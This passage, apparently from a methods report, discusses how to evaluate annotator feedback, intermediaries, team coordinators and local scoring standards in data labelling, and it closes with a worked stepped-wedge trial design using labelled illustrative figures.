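Nangia and colleagues conclude that expert judgement works and crowd judgement does not. They note that alpha was 0.65 among expert graders and 0.33 among crowd graders, so the promoted workers' grades were a noisy basis for feedback or selection. However, the experts' advantage depends on this subset of questions. On the full sets, RoBERTa's accuracy was almost the same for questions from the expert group (81.3%) and the group with promoted graders (81.8%).

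The trial also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection, since only about 20% of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round. Agreement would have been a poor measure of success here. Alpha among people answering the questions was 0.67 for questions from the expert group and 0.81 for those from workers who only wrote questions, probably because the expert group's questions were harder.

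The workers in both experiments wrote text and did not rate AI outputs, but the results still give developers reason to test promoted reviewers before relying on them. A developer can have several reviewers grade the same work independently and compare their grades with an expert reference. The results are also a reason to include a self-assessment checklist, as a cheaper alternative, in any trial of expert feedback.

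### Working through an intermediary

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes about a year of work at IBM with two groups of annotators. To create conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents, the annotators wrote questions, selected passages and edited the chatbot's replies. Seven annotators worked for IBM and could message or call the researchers. The other forty worked for an outside firm, whose representative relayed all their questions and chose how to pass on feedback.

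| Average per conversation | Direct contact, pilot | Direct contact, main task | Intermediary, pilot | Intermediary, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Edited replies | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

Rosenthal and colleagues count more turns, edits and passages as signs of quality, and conclude that closer contact produced better conversations. Much of the difference in edits comes from the length of the conversations, since edits per turn rose by about 0.5 with direct contact and 0.4 with the intermediary. Length is a weaker explanation for the difference in passages, which rose from 1.1 to about 2.3 per turn with direct contact and from 1.1 to 1.7 with the intermediary.

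Besides contact, the two groups differed in pay and experience. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour and the others per accepted conversation, and paying per conversation rewards short ones. IBM's own annotators were also more experienced. They later reviewed both groups' work, and accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the other group's. The outside firm had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations, so the main-task figures for that group cover only conversations that passed the firm's screening. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not controlled, and it can't show how much an intermediary changes the quality of annotators' work.

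The researchers received no comments on their tutorials from the outside annotators, yet many faults in those annotators' early conversations matched problems that IBM's own annotators had raised directly. Working through an intermediary can evidently leave researchers unaware that their instructions are confusing.

In the position paper *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue that researchers often blame annotators for faults in the task design. They imagine a team that tells annotators only to find labels that represent a good chatbot output. Even careful annotators would have to guess what the team wanted. A coordinator who mistook the resulting disagreement for carelessness might retrain or remove annotators instead of having the rubric clarified. A trial should therefore count how many questions reach the people who write the rubric and how many lead to a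 change in it.

### Local standards

If each team has its own coordinator, its members may agree closely on a standard that no other team uses. The best evidence of this comes from Baird and colleagues, who studied 567 exam markers in 110 teams of about five. Each team discussed sample scripts with its supervisor on a training day, then its members independently marked five scripts for which the principal examiner had already set the correct scores. After allowing for the type of rubric and the monitoring system, differences between teams explained 16% of the remaining variation in accuracy, compared with only 6% for differences between markers within teams.

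Baird and colleagues suggest that supervisors created different scoring cultures. The supervisors did not set the correct scores, so differences in how they re-marked scripts can't explain the differences between teams. But the study was observational, and some supervisors may have had better markers from the start. Teams account for about 73% of the combined team and marker variation, so by the design effect formula, a team of five would provide little more information than one independent marker.

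The study also shows why a coordinator, like a trainer, shouldn't set the reference scores for their own team. Differences between teams looked smaller when measured against supervisors' scores than against the principal examiner's.

To test for local standards, the researcher has raters from every team judge the same unseen items and compares agreement within and between teams, as with separate calibration sessions. A gap that appears after coordinators start work suggests that they are teaching different rules. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, the newcomer's low agreement with two returning annotators might reflect a local standard, but an unusually strict or lenient newcomer would produce the same result.

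The researcher can also send the coordinators the same difficult questions to answer separately. If six coordinators split three to three on a question, 9 of the 15 pairs of teams will receive opposite rulings. If the question affects 10% of items and raters follow their coordinators, about 6% of all comparisons between teams will involve opposite rulings. Settling the question centrally would prevent this, provided the ruling is good.

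### Randomising teams and rotating coordinators

The right unit to randomize depends on which part of the job is being tested. If raters don't see the corrections, a researcher can randomly choose which items go to a reviewer, since review then changes only the final labels. Individual feedback can go to randomly chosen raters within a team. Rulings and answers spread quickly among colleagues, so a researcher testing these should randomize whole teams and keep their communication channels separate to limit spread between teams.

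Teams without a coordinator still need a way to ask questions. If the existing process is a shared mailbox that the researchers answer, the control teams should keep it. Otherwise the trial compares having a coordinator with having no help. Anchor items should go to the researcher without passing through review. The main outcome should be the accuracy of first labels, and agreement on first labels, within and between teams, can be a secondary outcome.

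A trial with one coordinator can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person in it. Suppose three coordinators each spend one period with each of three teams, in random order, while three other teams work without one. Compared with the control teams, accuracy is 6 points higher under the first coordinator, 2 under the second and 1 under the third. The average gain of 3 points is a better guess for a newly hired coordinator than the first coordinator's 6, but it is still very uncertain. Treating the three as a random sample of possible coordinators gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −4 to 10 points, before allowing for other sampling error.

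As in a crossover, raters may carry one coordinator's rulings into the next period, so the researcher should report the first period separately.

### A stepped-wedge trial with six teams

A stepped-wedge trial is a staggered roll-out in which the researcher randomizes the order in which teams start. For example, with six teams and four periods, no team has a coordinator in the first period, and two more teams get one in each later period. The table shows made-up accuracy figures for first labels, with periods with a coordinator in bold.

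| Teams | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | **77%** | **79%** | **80%** |
| C and D | 72% | 75% | **81%** | **82%** |
| E and F | 68% | 71% | 73% | **78%** |

Average accuracy is 79.5% with a coordinator and 71.5% without, but the 8-point difference overstates the effect because most of the coordinated periods came later, when raters had more practice. From period 1 to period 2, teams A and B got coordinators and gained 7 points, while the other four teams gained 3. From period 2 to period 3, C and D got coordinators and gained 6 points, while E and F, which still had none, gained 2. Both comparisons give an effect of 4 points.

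A simple model for all four periods is

Y_jt = a_j + b_t + θX_jt + e_jt

Y_jt is team j's accuracy in period t, a_j is the team's usual level, and b_t is the change over time that all teams share. X_jt is 1 when the team has a coordinator and 0 otherwise, θ is the coordinator's effect, and e_jt is the remaining error. All teams should judge the same new items in each period, so that an easy set raises every team's score and becomes part of b_t.

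The model assumes that, without coordinators, every team would gain the same number of points each period (parallel trends). If A and B would have gained 3 points more than the others in period 2 anyway, the first comparison would give 7 points instead of 4. With only six teams, this could happen by chance even if the order is random.

The model also assumes that a coordinator has the same effect in every period. By period 4 every team has a coordinator, so the gain in E and F, which have just got theirs, can be compared only with the gains in teams that already had one. If the effect grows by a point in each period after a coordinator starts, those other teams gain an extra point in period 4, and the comparison gives 3 points instead of the 4 that E and F gained from getting a coordinator. The researcher should therefore also report an analysis of the first three periods alone.

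There are 90 ways to divide six teams among the three starting dates, so a permutation test can produce a p-value as low as about 0.01. The lowest possible p-value for a single comparison of three teams with the other three is 0.10.
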